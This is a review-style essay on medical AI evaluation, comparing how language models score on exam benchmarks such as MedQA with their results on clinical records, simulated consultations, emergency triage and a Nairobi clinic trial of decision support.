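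The choice of models probably matters more. Just over half the results concern OpenAI's GPT family, whose generations differ widely in strength. GPT-4 will outscore GPT-3.5 on almost any test. So 0.588 may be a fair guide to how well MedQA separates strong models from weak ones, but it is probably too high for a hospital choosing between models of similar strength to work on its own records.

### When every model scores about 95%

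Close rivals are now the usual case. OpenAI's o1-preview had already reached 96% on MedQA in 2024. The test has 1,273 questions, and a score on them is only an estimate of the share a model would get right over an unlimited supply of similar questions. For a model at 95%, the standard error (the typical size of the miss) is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,273) ≈ 0.006

or 0.6 of a point. Statisticians usually allow about twice that on either side, so the model's true rate could be anywhere from 93.8% to 96.2%.

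For models scoring 94%, 95% and 96%, each one-point gap is about 13 questions. If the models' mistakes are unrelated, the margin of error for the difference between two models is about 1.7 points, which is wider than the margin for either score. A one-point gap is within that margin, and the two-point gap between 94% and 96% is only just outside it. Because all the models answer the same questions, comparing their results question by question could detect smaller differences, but readers can't do that from a published table of percentages.

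Noise of this kind also weakens any correlation with clinical work:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(s² / (s² + e²))

where s is the standard deviation of the models' true scores and e is the standard error. (The formula is for ordinary correlations, but ranks behave in much the same way.) If s is 10 points, as it might be for a mixture of old and new models, a correlation of 0.59 barely changes. If s is half a point, it falls below 0.4, even though the exam and the clinical task are no less closely related than before.

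### BRIDGE and the fall from 92 to 44.8

Scores differ more between models on a benchmark made from clinical text. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2026, tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages. Most of the tasks use health records or case reports, and 19 use online consultations between patients and doctors. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the benchmark, reported in its announcement, *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care*, that the best model scored as high as 92 on medical exams but only 44.8% on BRIDGE.

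Those two numbers belong to different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 44.8 on BRIDGE, while the 92 is DeepSeek-R1's score on USMLE questions in another team's study. DeepSeek-R1 got 44.2 on BRIDGE, so the gap is about as large as the announcement implied. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) made a bigger mistake by explaining that the best model "handled fewer than half" of the clinical tasks. A BRIDGE score is an average of several different measures, and it isn't a percentage of tasks done properly. The best results on six of the eight types of task, when models received instructions but no examples, show how much it mixes together:

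| Type of task | Measure | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether one statement follows from another | Share correct | 87.6 |
| Classifying a text, for example by diagnosis | Share correct | 70.9 |
| Marking the diseases, symptoms and tests in a note | Match with the annotators' list | 49.4 |
| Summarising a note | Wording shared with a reference summary | 34.7 |
| Answering a health question | Wording shared with a reference answer | 18.4 |
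| Assigning standard medical codes | Match with the recorded codes | 9.9 |

Shared wording is a crude measure because it can give a good answer a very low score. If the reference answer is "probable appendicitis, refer to surgery" and a model writes "this looks like an inflamed appendix and a surgeon should see her today", the two have no words in common.

Models also did much better after seeing five solved examples of a task. DeepSeek-R1 rose from 44.2 to 51.4, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 43.8 to 55.5, the highest score. Five randomly chosen examples can show a model what the annotators counted as a symptom and how to lay out the answer, but they can't teach it much medicine, so some of the original shortfall must have come from not knowing these conventions. Medical coding is a more convincing weakness, because scores stayed around 15 even with examples, and hospitals need that work done.

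BRIDGE is also easier than real records in one respect, because for many tasks the researchers picked out the relevant fields and arranged them under headings such as "Chief Complaint". A model tested this way on the woman with abdominal pain wouldn't have had to read through eleven pages about her old kidney stone.

DeepSeek-R1 scores about 48 points lower on BRIDGE than on the exam, but BRIDGE has no human scores, so nobody knows how much of that gap is specific to the model. If doctors scored 80 on the exam and 45 on BRIDGE under the same rules, 35 points of the gap would come from the harder tasks and stricter marking, and only about 13 would be specific to the model. If doctors scored 80 on both, nearly all of the gap would be specific to the model. Kim and Yoon's data did include some doctors, and in their pooled estimates GPT-4 and GPT-4o often matched or beat them, though largely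 on vignettes and exam-style questions.

### From guideline questions to laboratory reports

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring how results change between exam questions and real patient records. It has 1,536 items in Chinese at three levels: 319 multiple-choice questions about guidelines, 852 short scenarios that state the clinical question and supply every fact needed, and 365 real laboratory reports with a little background and no stated problem.

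An invented report, similar to one of theirs, belongs to a 58-year-old man with a fatty liver. Two liver enzymes are slightly raised (AST is 62 and ALT is 49) and his platelet count is 150, at the low end of normal. None of these numbers is alarming alone, but doctors can combine them into a score for liver scarring called FIB-4:

age × AST / (platelets × √ALT) = 58 × 62 / (150 × 7) ≈ 3.4

A common threshold for likely advanced scarring is a score of 2.67. A question about the guideline would ask for that threshold, and a scenario would supply the four numbers needed to calculate the score and ask about the patient's risk. The laboratory report lists those numbers among many other results and doesn't mention scarring, so the model has to recognise that it should calculate the score.

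Ten models were tested on all three levels. Physicians wrote the rubrics for scoring the scenarios and reports, and any safety-critical error reduced the score for that item to zero.

| Level | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline questions | 97.5% | 99.7% |
| Standardized scenarios | 29.2% | 65.8% |
| Real laboratory reports | 18.2% | 44.7% |

The guideline questions were clearly saturated, since the best model answered at most seven more questions correctly than the worst. They could not have helped anyone choose a model for the other two levels.

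More surprisingly, the models' results on the scenarios didn't predict their results on the reports well either. The rank correlation was 0.19. Qwen3.8-Max came third on the scenarios and ninth on the reports, while OpenEvidence, a commercial tool for doctors, came seventh on the scenarios and first on the reports. But with only ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.51 to 0.73, which is compatible with fairly strong agreement as well as with none.

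In the laboratory scoring, models earned 77% of the points for spotting the relevant results, 39% for calculations such as FIB-4, and 16% for recommending what to do next. They earned 16.5% for matching the case to published evidence, but those points required naming a supporting source, usually a Chinese guideline. Models were only asked to interpret the case, so a model could reach the right conclusion about the man's liver and still lose those points. Longer answers scored higher, by about six percentage points per 1,000 characters.

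Zhao and colleagues accept that difficulty alone can't explain the differences between levels, because the format, rubrics and information all change at once. They also didn't measure how doctors would perform on the same tasks. A cleaner test would present the same patients in all three forms, mark the answers under the same rubric and give the cases to doctors as well. If doctors noticed the 58-year-old's scarring as often in the report as in the scenario, but a model noticed it only in the scenario, the test would have measured a drop in the model's performance that doctors don't share.

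### General models against clinical tools

Hospitals also have to choose between general models and products built for medicine. Earlier results gave little support for specialised training. Kim and Yoon found that models with extra medical training had no substantial advantage over general models of similar size, and most medical models in BRIDGE did worse than their general counterparts. One small version of Llama 3.1 scored 29.0, while a medical model built on it scored 20.2. Wu and colleagues suggest that medical models are often built on outdated general models and trained too heavily on medical question sets. If so, preparing a model for exam questions may do little to help it read clinical notes, and may even make it worse at reading them.

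Doctors already use commercial clinical tools widely. The journalist Simon Spichak reports the company's estimate that 40% of physicians use OpenEvidence. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their preprint used 1,000 items from MedQA and HealthBench, a set of health conversations in which graders mark the replies against criteria written by doctors. The version that *Nature Medicine* published in 2026 also covers real queries from clinicians. The general models led on both benchmarks and on the clinicians' queries.

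This is some evidence in favour of exams, because the same group of products did better on both MedQA and the clinicians' own questions. The evidence is limited, since the study included only two clinical tools and it is much easier for two tests to agree on which group is better than on the order of individual models.

The result is also in dispute. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, a reviewer of the first version accepted that general models may well score highly on standard benchmarks, but saw "fundamental flaws" in the design and conclusions. *Nature Medicine* later published a critique by Beaulieu-Jones and Nemati, who argued that the benchmarks were too limited to support the conclusion. Feng and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result. They asked physicians to grade answers to real queries in their own specialties, and a clinical tool came first.

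Zhao's team also ranked two medical systems, Baichuan-M4 and OpenEvidence, first and second overall. But they used OpenEvidence through its website and most of the other models through programming interfaces, so the conditions weren't equal. The conflicting results are probably due largely to which questions each team chose and who marked the answers. For a hospital, a trial on its own doctors' queries would be more useful than any of these rankings. Such a trial still wouldn't settle whether patients benefit, and Spichak found little independent evidence of patient benefit for either kind of product.

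## Diagnosis when the model must gather the facts

The laboratory reports in Zhao's study listed every number the model needed, but on a ward someone first has to order those tests. When a model has to request facts, it must identify what is missing, choose what to ask for next and determine when it has enough information to stop, all of which exam writers do for the candidate.

### A simulated emergency department

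Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, built a test of this from the records of 2,400 people who came to a Boston emergency department with abdominal pain. Each had one of four conditions: appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), pancreatitis (an inflamed pancreas) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). The team wanted several diseases with the same main symptom because, as it explained in *We Need More Realistic Benchmarks for AI Models in Medicine*, a model that works only for appendicitis is of little use. A doctor would have to suspect appendicitis before turning to it.

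The model starts with a doctor's note of the patient's story and writes out its reasoning. It then either requests a physical examination, a laboratory test or a scan, or gives a diagnosis and a treatment plan. A program looks up each request in the patient's record and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a diagnosis.

Suppose a patient has had severe pain in the upper abdomen since last night, spreading to his back. His test results are already in the record, but the model sees only those it requests. It requests an examination, which finds that the upper abdomen is tender, and then a blood count, which shows raised white cells. It then requests an ultrasound and gets the radiologist's description of gallstones, but not the radiologist's conclusion, which the researchers removed because it often named the disease. These findings could fit an inflamed gallbladder,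 and a model that settled on a diagnosis too early would stop here. If it also requests lipase, a pancreatic enzyme, the result is 1,900, where the upper limit of normal is about 60, and the diagnosis is pancreatitis.

The researchers also gave the models the same patients with all the relevant results in one message.

| Model | All facts supplied | Facts on request | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
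| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% | 13.3 |
| OASST | 67.8% | 54.9% | 12.9 |
| WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% | 11.2 |

Four hospital doctors diagnosed 80 of these patients with all the facts supplied and averaged 89%. The models scored 16 to 25 points lower on the same patients, so the models had trouble interpreting the facts even when they didn't have to gather them. The doctors did not try the version in which they had to request the facts, so we can't tell how much their scores would have dropped.

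The models often left out basic steps. WizardLM requested a physical examination for only 64% of patients. OASST requested pancreatic enzyme tests for 56.5% of the patients with pancreatitis and correctly diagnosed 44.1% of them. The doctors who treated these patients ordered every category of blood test that the guidelines call for.

The order of the facts also affected the answers. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis varied by up to 18 points when the researchers rearranged the same examination findings, laboratory results and scans. The best order differed from disease to disease.

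More surprisingly, the models usually did best with the patient's story and only one kind of result. Llama 2 Chat gained 21.6 points on pancreatitis when it saw only the laboratory results, and 18.5 points on cholecystitis when it saw only the scan reports. A doctor would already have to suspect the right disease to know which kind of result to give the model. The benefit of less information also makes the fall in the table more telling, because a model that requested only a few results might have been expected to beat one that received them all. The models did worse, presumably because they often missed the result that mattered, though they also struggled with the format for making requests.

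These results are now out of date, because all the models were versions of Llama 2, which could take in only about 2,400 words at a time and had to summarise as it went along. The rules for using the hospital data did not allow the researchers to send it to GPT-4.

### Current models on the same hospital's records

Hager's group repeated the work with newer models in November 2026. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026) first supplied all the facts for the original four conditions. They then built a new test in which the model must request the facts, with 10,000 cases and 19 conditions, including heart attacks and pneumonia.

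| Model | All facts, four conditions | On request, 19 conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88.7% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, more reasoning | 88.6% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3.6 35B, no reasoning | 90.4% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 82.0% | 51.3% |

The two columns use different cases, so the difference between them does not exactly measure how much having to ask for facts lowers a model's score. The request test has more diseases to choose from, but it also lists the 19 possible answers. Even so, the progress is obvious. When given all the facts, most of these models come close to the 89% that doctors averaged in 2024, and none of them is its developer's strongest.

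Qwen3.5 2B is tiny by current standards, yet with the facts supplied it beats every model in the 2024 study. When it has to request them, it gets only about half the cases right, and 31% of its requests were repeats or went over the limits. The scores of all the models lie within about 8 points of each other when the facts are supplied, but spread over 37 points when the models must request them. A buyer who saw only the supplied-facts scores would have little warning that the smallest model is weak at gathering facts.

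In *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that requests facts and keeps notes on what it learned from earlier cases. They tested it on the 80 patients whom the doctors had diagnosed. It reached 90.4% accuracy, against 88.8% for the doctors, who had all the facts. That difference is about one patient in 80, and the comparison is uneven because the agent's notes came from other patients in the same collection, all of whom had one of the same four diseases. The researchers had mixed 20 patients with other conditions into the doctors' cases so that the doctors would not notice the pattern.

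In all these tests, a doctor has already questioned the patient. The patient's story comes from the discharge summary, which staff write at the end of the stay. In the test with 19 conditions, the model starts with only basic details and the main complaint, but it can request the story already written up. Schwethelm and colleagues acknowledge that such summaries may leave out distracting observations and the doubts doctors had at the time.

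### Separating the conversation from the answer options

CRAFT-MD, the framework in Johri, Jeong and colleagues' *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (2025), uses 2,000 short cases, 1,800 of them from MedQA. In one version, the model reads the case as a vignette. In another, it has to take the history itself by interviewing a simulated user, which has the vignette and answers in everyday language. In each version, the model either chooses from four answer options or gives a diagnosis in its own words. GPT-4 was the strongest of the four models in the main comparison.

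| What GPT-4 received | Four options | No options |
|---|---|---|
| The vignette | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| A conversation with the patient | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| The patient's opening statement only | 52.0% | 13.3% |
| Its own conversation, rewritten as a paragraph | 66.9% | 27.2% |

Every figure comes from the same set of cases, so the effect of each change in format can be measured separately. GPT-4's score fell by 55.6 points between the most exam-like version and an open-ended conversation. Removing the answer options lowered the score by 33.4 points for vignettes and 36.3 for conversations. Replacing the vignette with a conversation lowered it less, by 19.3 points with options and 22.2 without. Anyone who compared only the most exam-like version with the open-ended conversation might have attributed the whole drop to the conversation.

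Lucky guesses explain little of that. If GPT-4 knew the answer to a share k of the vignettes and guessed blindly on the rest, its score with four options would be

k + (1 − k)/4

A score of 82% implies that the model could answer 76% of the questions without guessing, so guessing accounts for about 6 of the 33.4 points lost when the options were removed. The options also act as hints. Part of the drop comes from questions that had several defensible answers without the options. Removing the options made no real difference to dermatologists who answered the skin cases as vignettes. They scored 86% with options and 87% without.

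The last two rows of the table help to explain why GPT-4 scored lower in conversation. Its follow-up questions raised its score with answer options from 52.0% to 62.7%. Rewriting the finished conversation as a paragraph added another 4.2 points, which suggests that GPT-4 had obtained some facts without putting them together. The other 15 points of the loss probably come mostly from facts it never obtained. The instructions may be partly responsible, because they told the model to ask about symptoms, medical history, medicines and family history but did not mention examinations or tests, which many MedQA questions include. However, the test was easier than a real consultation in one respect, because the simulated patient nearly always answered accurately, while real patients often leave facts out.

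GPT-4 is old, but the pattern has lasted. A separate team found a similar fall on neurosurgery board questions, described in *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation*. *ResidencyRL* (2026) has CRAFT-MD results for a much stronger model:

| | Four options | No options |
|---|---|---|
| Vignette | 94.2% | 81.3% |
| Conversation | 82.4% | 58.1% |

With answer options, the conversation format lowered this model's score by 11.8 points, far less than it lowered GPT-4's. Without them, the drop was 23.2 points, about the same as GPT-4's, though this model started from a much higher score. A list of four diseases probably helps a model choose correctly even with an incomplete history, because it only has to pick the best fit. Extra training in simulated consultations raised the 58.1% to 62.8%, a modest gain.

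### Not asking, and asking the wrong thing

A model that gives a wrong diagnosis after a conversation may have stopped before asking for something essential, asked many questions that didn't help, or received the decisive fact and kept its earlier answer. These failures need different remedies. A checklist of essential tests would help a model that doesn't ask for them, but not one that ignores the results. All three failures could occur with the woman with abdominal pain, whose record has no pregnancy test.

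| Failure | What the model does | How researchers can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Not asking | Diagnoses gastroenteritis without requesting a pregnancy test | List the essential facts it never requested |
| Asking the wrong thing | Asks at length about food and travel, but not where the pain began | Give it a better interviewer's conversation and see if it improves |
| Not revising | Learns that the pregnancy test is positive and still answers gastroenteritis | Fix the conversation and record its answer as each fact arrives |

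Dermatologists looked for the first failure in 180 of the CRAFT-MD conversations. GPT-4 had gathered the complete relevant history in 71% of its conversations. An expert could name a single most likely diagnosis from the information it had gathered in only 53%, so it often stopped asking questions too soon.

A missing test isn't always a mistake, though. When Schwethelm and colleagues told Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to reason more, it made about half as many requests. The share of pancreatitis cases in which it obtained every recommended kind of blood test fell from 79% to 47%, but its accuracy across all 19 conditions rose from 81.9% to 84.2%. A scan can establish a diagnosis without the blood tests. But some of the skipped tests measure how severe the pancreatitis is, which matters for treatment, and a score based only on diagnosis doesn't reflect their omission.

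The best evidence on asking the wrong thing comes from Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues (2026), in *Hx2Dx*. They turned 1,000 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The model starts from a one-sentence referral, and in up to 50 turns it can question the patient or request any test that the real doctors ran. All seven models did much worse this way than when they received the full case. (The scores count partly correct diagnoses as successes.)

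| Model | Full case | Own consultation | GLM's consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | 54.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 52.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 48.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 45.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 44.9% |

The rank correlation between the first two columns is 0.79, so the full cases separate strong models from weak ones fairly well. They are less useful for choosing among the top models, because GPT-6 Luna drops from first to third.

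For the last column, the researchers took the consultations of GLM 5.3 Flash, the best interviewer, removed its diagnoses and had the other models make their own. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy doubled, which shows that its own questions had been a large part of its problem. Asking more questions would not necessarily have helped. GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 3 both used nearly all of their 50 turns, but their scores were more than 20 points apart, and consultations that ended in a wrong diagnosis were no shorter than the successful ones.

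Even with GLM's questions, every model scored at least 9.9 points lower than on the full case. Ravenda and colleagues attribute this gap to facts that GLM failed to obtain. That is probably mostly right, but the rewritten conversations in CRAFT-MD suggest that a long exchange is also harder to use than an ordered case. The full case is also a rather generous standard, because it includes tests that a doctor would order only after suspecting the disease.

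Doctors find such consultations hard too. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), resident physicians questioned the same kind of simulated patient as the models did, in 60 difficult cases with a limit of 20 turns. The physicians diagnosed 48% of the cases correctly, compared with 27% for the models, and needed 40% fewer turns. Sixty cases are too few to measure the gap precisely, but the result suggests that models score low in conversation partly because the cases are hard and partly because of a weakness in the models.

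### Early lists of possible diagnoses

A good question usually comes from having more than one disease in mind. A doctor who suspects both appendicitis and an ectopic pregnancy will ask for a pregnancy test, because the result distinguishes between them. Doctors call the early list of possible diseases the differential diagnosis.

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The cases supply the facts in stages, so the model doesn't have to request them. It has to name the possible diseases, choose tests, make a final diagnosis and plan treatment. The models did best on the final diagnosis and worst on the early list of possible diseases, where their failure rates often exceeded 80%.

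That figure exaggerates the problem because a response counted as a failure unless it included every correct item and no incorrect one. A model that judged each of ten candidate diseases correctly 85% of the time would get the whole list right only about 20% of the time (0.85^10 ≈ 0.20). In the study's statistical analysis of accuracy, the early lists scored about 21 points below the final diagnoses, which is still a considerable gap.

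Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle too early on a single answer, while clinicians keep several possibilities open. The failure rates alone can't establish this, because listing one disease too many counted as a failure, just as listing too few did. The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off and did not test doctors under the same rule. The study does show that a model's correct final diagnosis, made once it has the facts, is poor evidence that it identified the right possibilities at the start.

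### Holding to the first complaint

Emergency triage is a better setting for testing whether a model revises its judgment. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave six models conversations between a nurse and a patient, one section at a time. The nurse's questions were fixed, so poor questioning by a model could not cause errors. At five points, each model rated the patient's urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The study measured agreement with the correct rating on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance, with large errors counting more than small ones.

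With the completed triage record, the models scored between 0.59 and 0.70, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. They did worse with the conversations at every point, and their scores hardly improved after the first four turns, in which the patient says what is wrong. Deleting this opening complaint lowered the scores, while deleting later parts of the conversation made almost no difference. When the complaint was moved to the end, the scores returned to normal once the models reached it. Turning on the models' reasoning modes didn't solve the problem.

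In another version, the models could wait for more of the conversation before committing to a rating. Most committed a quarter or half of the way through the conversation that followed the complaint. Three experienced clinicians who rated 50 of the conversations tended to wait longer. Each scored at least 0.887, while the best model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.295.

When the researchers asked Claude and GPT-5.5 to pick out warning signs from the rest of the conversation, both found more in the urgent cases, so the models had not simply missed the later facts. The four open models, whose internal probabilities the researchers could read, changed their estimates in the wrong direction as the conversation went on. The typical probability of the correct rating fell to between a half and a sixth of its starting value.

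*ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) also treats asking questions and using the answers as separate skills. It scores the questions a model asks at triage separately from the rating the model gives after reading a finished conversation. It found that models good at one were not consistently good at the other.

The clinicians' near-perfect agreement in the Srirag study calls for some caution because models wrote the conversations from cases whose urgency was already known, which may have made the right rating unusually clear to an expert. Real triage is messier, and Zhu and colleagues cite a study of more than five million emergency visits in which 32.2% were classed as mistriaged, mostly as too urgent. The models also failed to use later facts in 50 conversations that clinicians had written, so this failure isn't just a product of artificial dialogue. Still, the gap between models and nurses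 in a real emergency department is probably smaller than 0.295 against 0.887.

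## Unedited emergency records and live clinics

A model that is poor at gathering facts may still be good at reading an untidy record that someone else compiled. The best evidence for this comes from a Boston emergency department. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (*Science*, April 2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues compared OpenAI's o1 models with doctors, first on written cases and then on the notes of real emergency patients.

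### The written cases

All five experiments with written cases used o1-preview, an early version of o1 from September 2024. The largest had 143 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In 78.3% of them, the model's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one, and its first suggestion was correct in 52%. It also chose the right next test in 87.5% of the cases where a next test was relevant.

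Three of the smaller experiments had doctors' scores for comparison:

| Task | Cases | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Doctors without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a diagnosis (share with full marks) | 20, each in four stages | 98% | 59% | 35% (attending physicians) |
| Deciding how to manage a patient (median score) | 5 | 89% | 42% | 34% |
| Diagnosing unpublished cases (median score) | 6 | 97% | 92% | 74% |

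Brodeur and colleagues write that the model outperformed doctors in every experiment, which slightly overstates the results. Its lead on the six unpublished cases was not statistically significant, and it was not significantly better than doctors at listing dangerous diagnoses that nobody should miss. In the fifth experiment, the model and clinicians estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test. In a case about urinary infection, experts put the probability after a positive test at 8.3% at most. The model's typical answer was 90% and clinicians' was 80%, according to the study's preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024).

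### Did the model remember the journal cases?

The journal's cases are published, so o1-preview may have seen some of them in training. Its training data end in October 2023. It got 79.8% of the cases from before that date right and 73.5% of the later ones. If its true accuracy were the same on both sets, a gap at least this big would occur by chance 59% of the time (p = 0.59).

That doesn't show that the true gap is zero. The percentages fit 87 correct out of 109 older cases and 25 out of 34 newer ones, which gives the difference a standard error of

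√(0.798 × 0.202 / 109 + 0.735 × 0.265 / 34) ≈ 0.085

or 8.5 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from a score 10 points higher on the new cases to one 23 points lower. Memory can't account for most of the model's success, because its score would then have collapsed on the new cases. But it could have added 10 or even 20 points on the old ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 6.3 points, the researchers would need about 700 cases on each side of the cutoff, and they found fewer than 40 suitable cases a year.

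The six unpublished cases are a useful second check because researchers have kept them private to prevent memorisation. The model did very well on them, though six is a small number. Memorisation is also unlikely to explain the emergency results, because hospital notes are confidential.

### Seventy-six emergency patients

For the emergency experiment, the researchers drew 80 patients at random from a two-week period at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. All had come through the emergency department and gone on to a general medical ward or medical intensive care. The published analysis covers 76 of them. (The preprint had 79, so its percentages are slightly different.)

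The researchers took text from each patient's record at three points in care, without tidying it up:

- At triage, they took the nurse's note, the main complaint, the vital signs, an urgency rating and a presumptive diagnosis.
- From the emergency doctor's assessment, they took the history, examination, test results, imaging reports and the doctor's reasoning.
- On admission, they took the ward team's history, examination, assessment and plan.

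At each point, o1 and two attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) read the same text and listed up to five diagnoses. Two other attending physicians had already determined the true diagnosis from the whole record, including follow-up visits. They graded the lists without being told who or what had produced them. A list counted as a success if it contained the true diagnosis or something very close.

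| Point in care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

o1's lead was largest at triage, when the record contained the least information. It succeeded for 51 patients, compared with 42 and 38 for the two physicians. By admission, it led the better physician by only two patients, and the study found statistically significant differences only at the first two points.

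The two graders gave the same score to 54% of the lists and settled the rest by discussion. They usually couldn't tell a doctor's list from a model's, and one of them answered "can't tell" for 83.6%. When that grader did guess, the guess was nearly always right, with 15.2% of all lists identified correctly and about 1% incorrectly. Recognizing the source could have affected the scores, but this grader guessed on only about one list in six, so it probably doesn't explain the whole lead at triage.

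### What the notes already contained

The notes were untidy, but clinicians had already chosen what went into them. A nurse decided what to ask at triage, a doctor decided which tests to order, and both wrote down what seemed relevant. From the second point onward, the notes also included the treating doctors' reasoning. The ward team's assessment would often name the suspected disease, a kind of clue that Hager's group removed from its radiology reports. The comparison with the two physicians is still fair because they read the same text, but some of o1's 81.6% at admission probably came from the ward team's reasoning.

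The experiment also tested only part of an emergency doctor's job. Brodeur and colleagues point out that o1 received only text, so it could not judge how distressed a patient looked or examine a scan. It gave a second opinion at fixed points and never had to decide when it had enough information. They also acknowledge that emergency decisions are often less about the exact diagnosis than about triage, immediate treatment and whether to admit, discharge or transfer the patient. Every patient in the sample had been admitted, so the study can't show whether o1 would have identified people who could safely go home.

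The comparison physicians were internal medicine specialists working from the same notes, not the emergency doctors who had treated the patients. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, made a similar objection in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. He considered the study excellent but thought the press release went too far in saying that the model had beaten doctors at "emergency room decisions". Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield noted in the same collection that nobody had analysed which patients the model got wrong. The average would not reveal whether its errors were concentrated among elderly people, for example.

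*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that includes some of the missing decisions. It has 25,174 notes from 3,437 emergency patients at another large academic hospital, and a model must rate urgency, choose among ten dispositions and give the final diagnosis. DeepSeek-R1 matched the recorded urgency rating 61.4% of the time and the exact diagnostic billing code 29.6% of the time. The second figure is far below o1's results in Boston, but matching an exact code is a much stricter test than including something close in a list of five diagnoses.

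### Good at reading, poor at asking

The Boston study tested a different step from the studies in which models have to request facts, so its result doesn't necessarily contradict the low scores in those studies. In Boston, nurses and doctors had already gathered the information. *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026) quotes Adam Rodman, one of the Boston study's senior researchers, as saying that models are "really good at integrating information that a physician curates from other sources". He thinks they are also good at taking a patient's history through conversation, but not at the rest of the investigation. His view of their history-taking is harder to reconcile with the results of the simulated consultations.

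The studies also use different comparisons. Brodeur's team compared o1 with doctors who had the same text, while the simulated consultations mostly compared each model with its own score on a complete case. A model could outperform a doctor at reading notes and still lose 30 points when it has to find the facts itself. It is also easier to get credit for a list of five diagnoses than for a single answer. For the woman with abdominal pain, a list of gastroenteritis, appendicitis and ectopic pregnancy would get full credit under the Boston rules if any of the three was right, even if the model never detected that the pregnancy test was missing.

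### AI Consult in Nairobi

A good second opinion helps a patient only if a clinician receives it in time and acts on it. Penda Health, a network of low-cost clinics in Nairobi, has taken part in two large studies of this. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check their notes in the background. Whenever an officer finishes a field such as the history or the diagnosis, the model reads the notes so far and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must acknowledge a red warning but can ignore the advice.

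*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 Penda clinics. Penda had randomly given an AI decision support tool to about half the officers in each clinic (57 with it, 49 without). A panel of 108 doctors graded the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had used the tool.

The researchers report the relative fall in errors and how many errors the tool would avert in a given number of visits. The error rates follow from these. For diagnosis, the tool averted errors in 5.5% of visits, a relative fall of 16%, so the rate without it was

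0.055 / 0.16 ≈ 35%

| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% |

The graders still found a treatment error in half the visits where officers had the tool. But they were not very consistent. When two graded the same visit, their agreement on whether there was an error was between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such inconsistency usually hides a real difference rather than creating a false one.

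A more serious problem is that the graders saw only the notes. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters against 490 by the end of the study. An officer who asks about fever and writes down the answer looks better than one who asks and doesn't, even if both patients get the same care. Some of the fall in history errors may be better note-keeping. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues designed their study of two Nigerian clinics, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026), to avoid this problem. Doctors at the clinics examined the same patients and judged the care plans blind, and laboratory tests provided a further check.

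In Nairobi, 3.8% of patients whose officers had the tool said eight days later that they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.23). Only about 39% answered the follow-up call. Patients' reports may also be a poor guide to the quality of care, since those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%).

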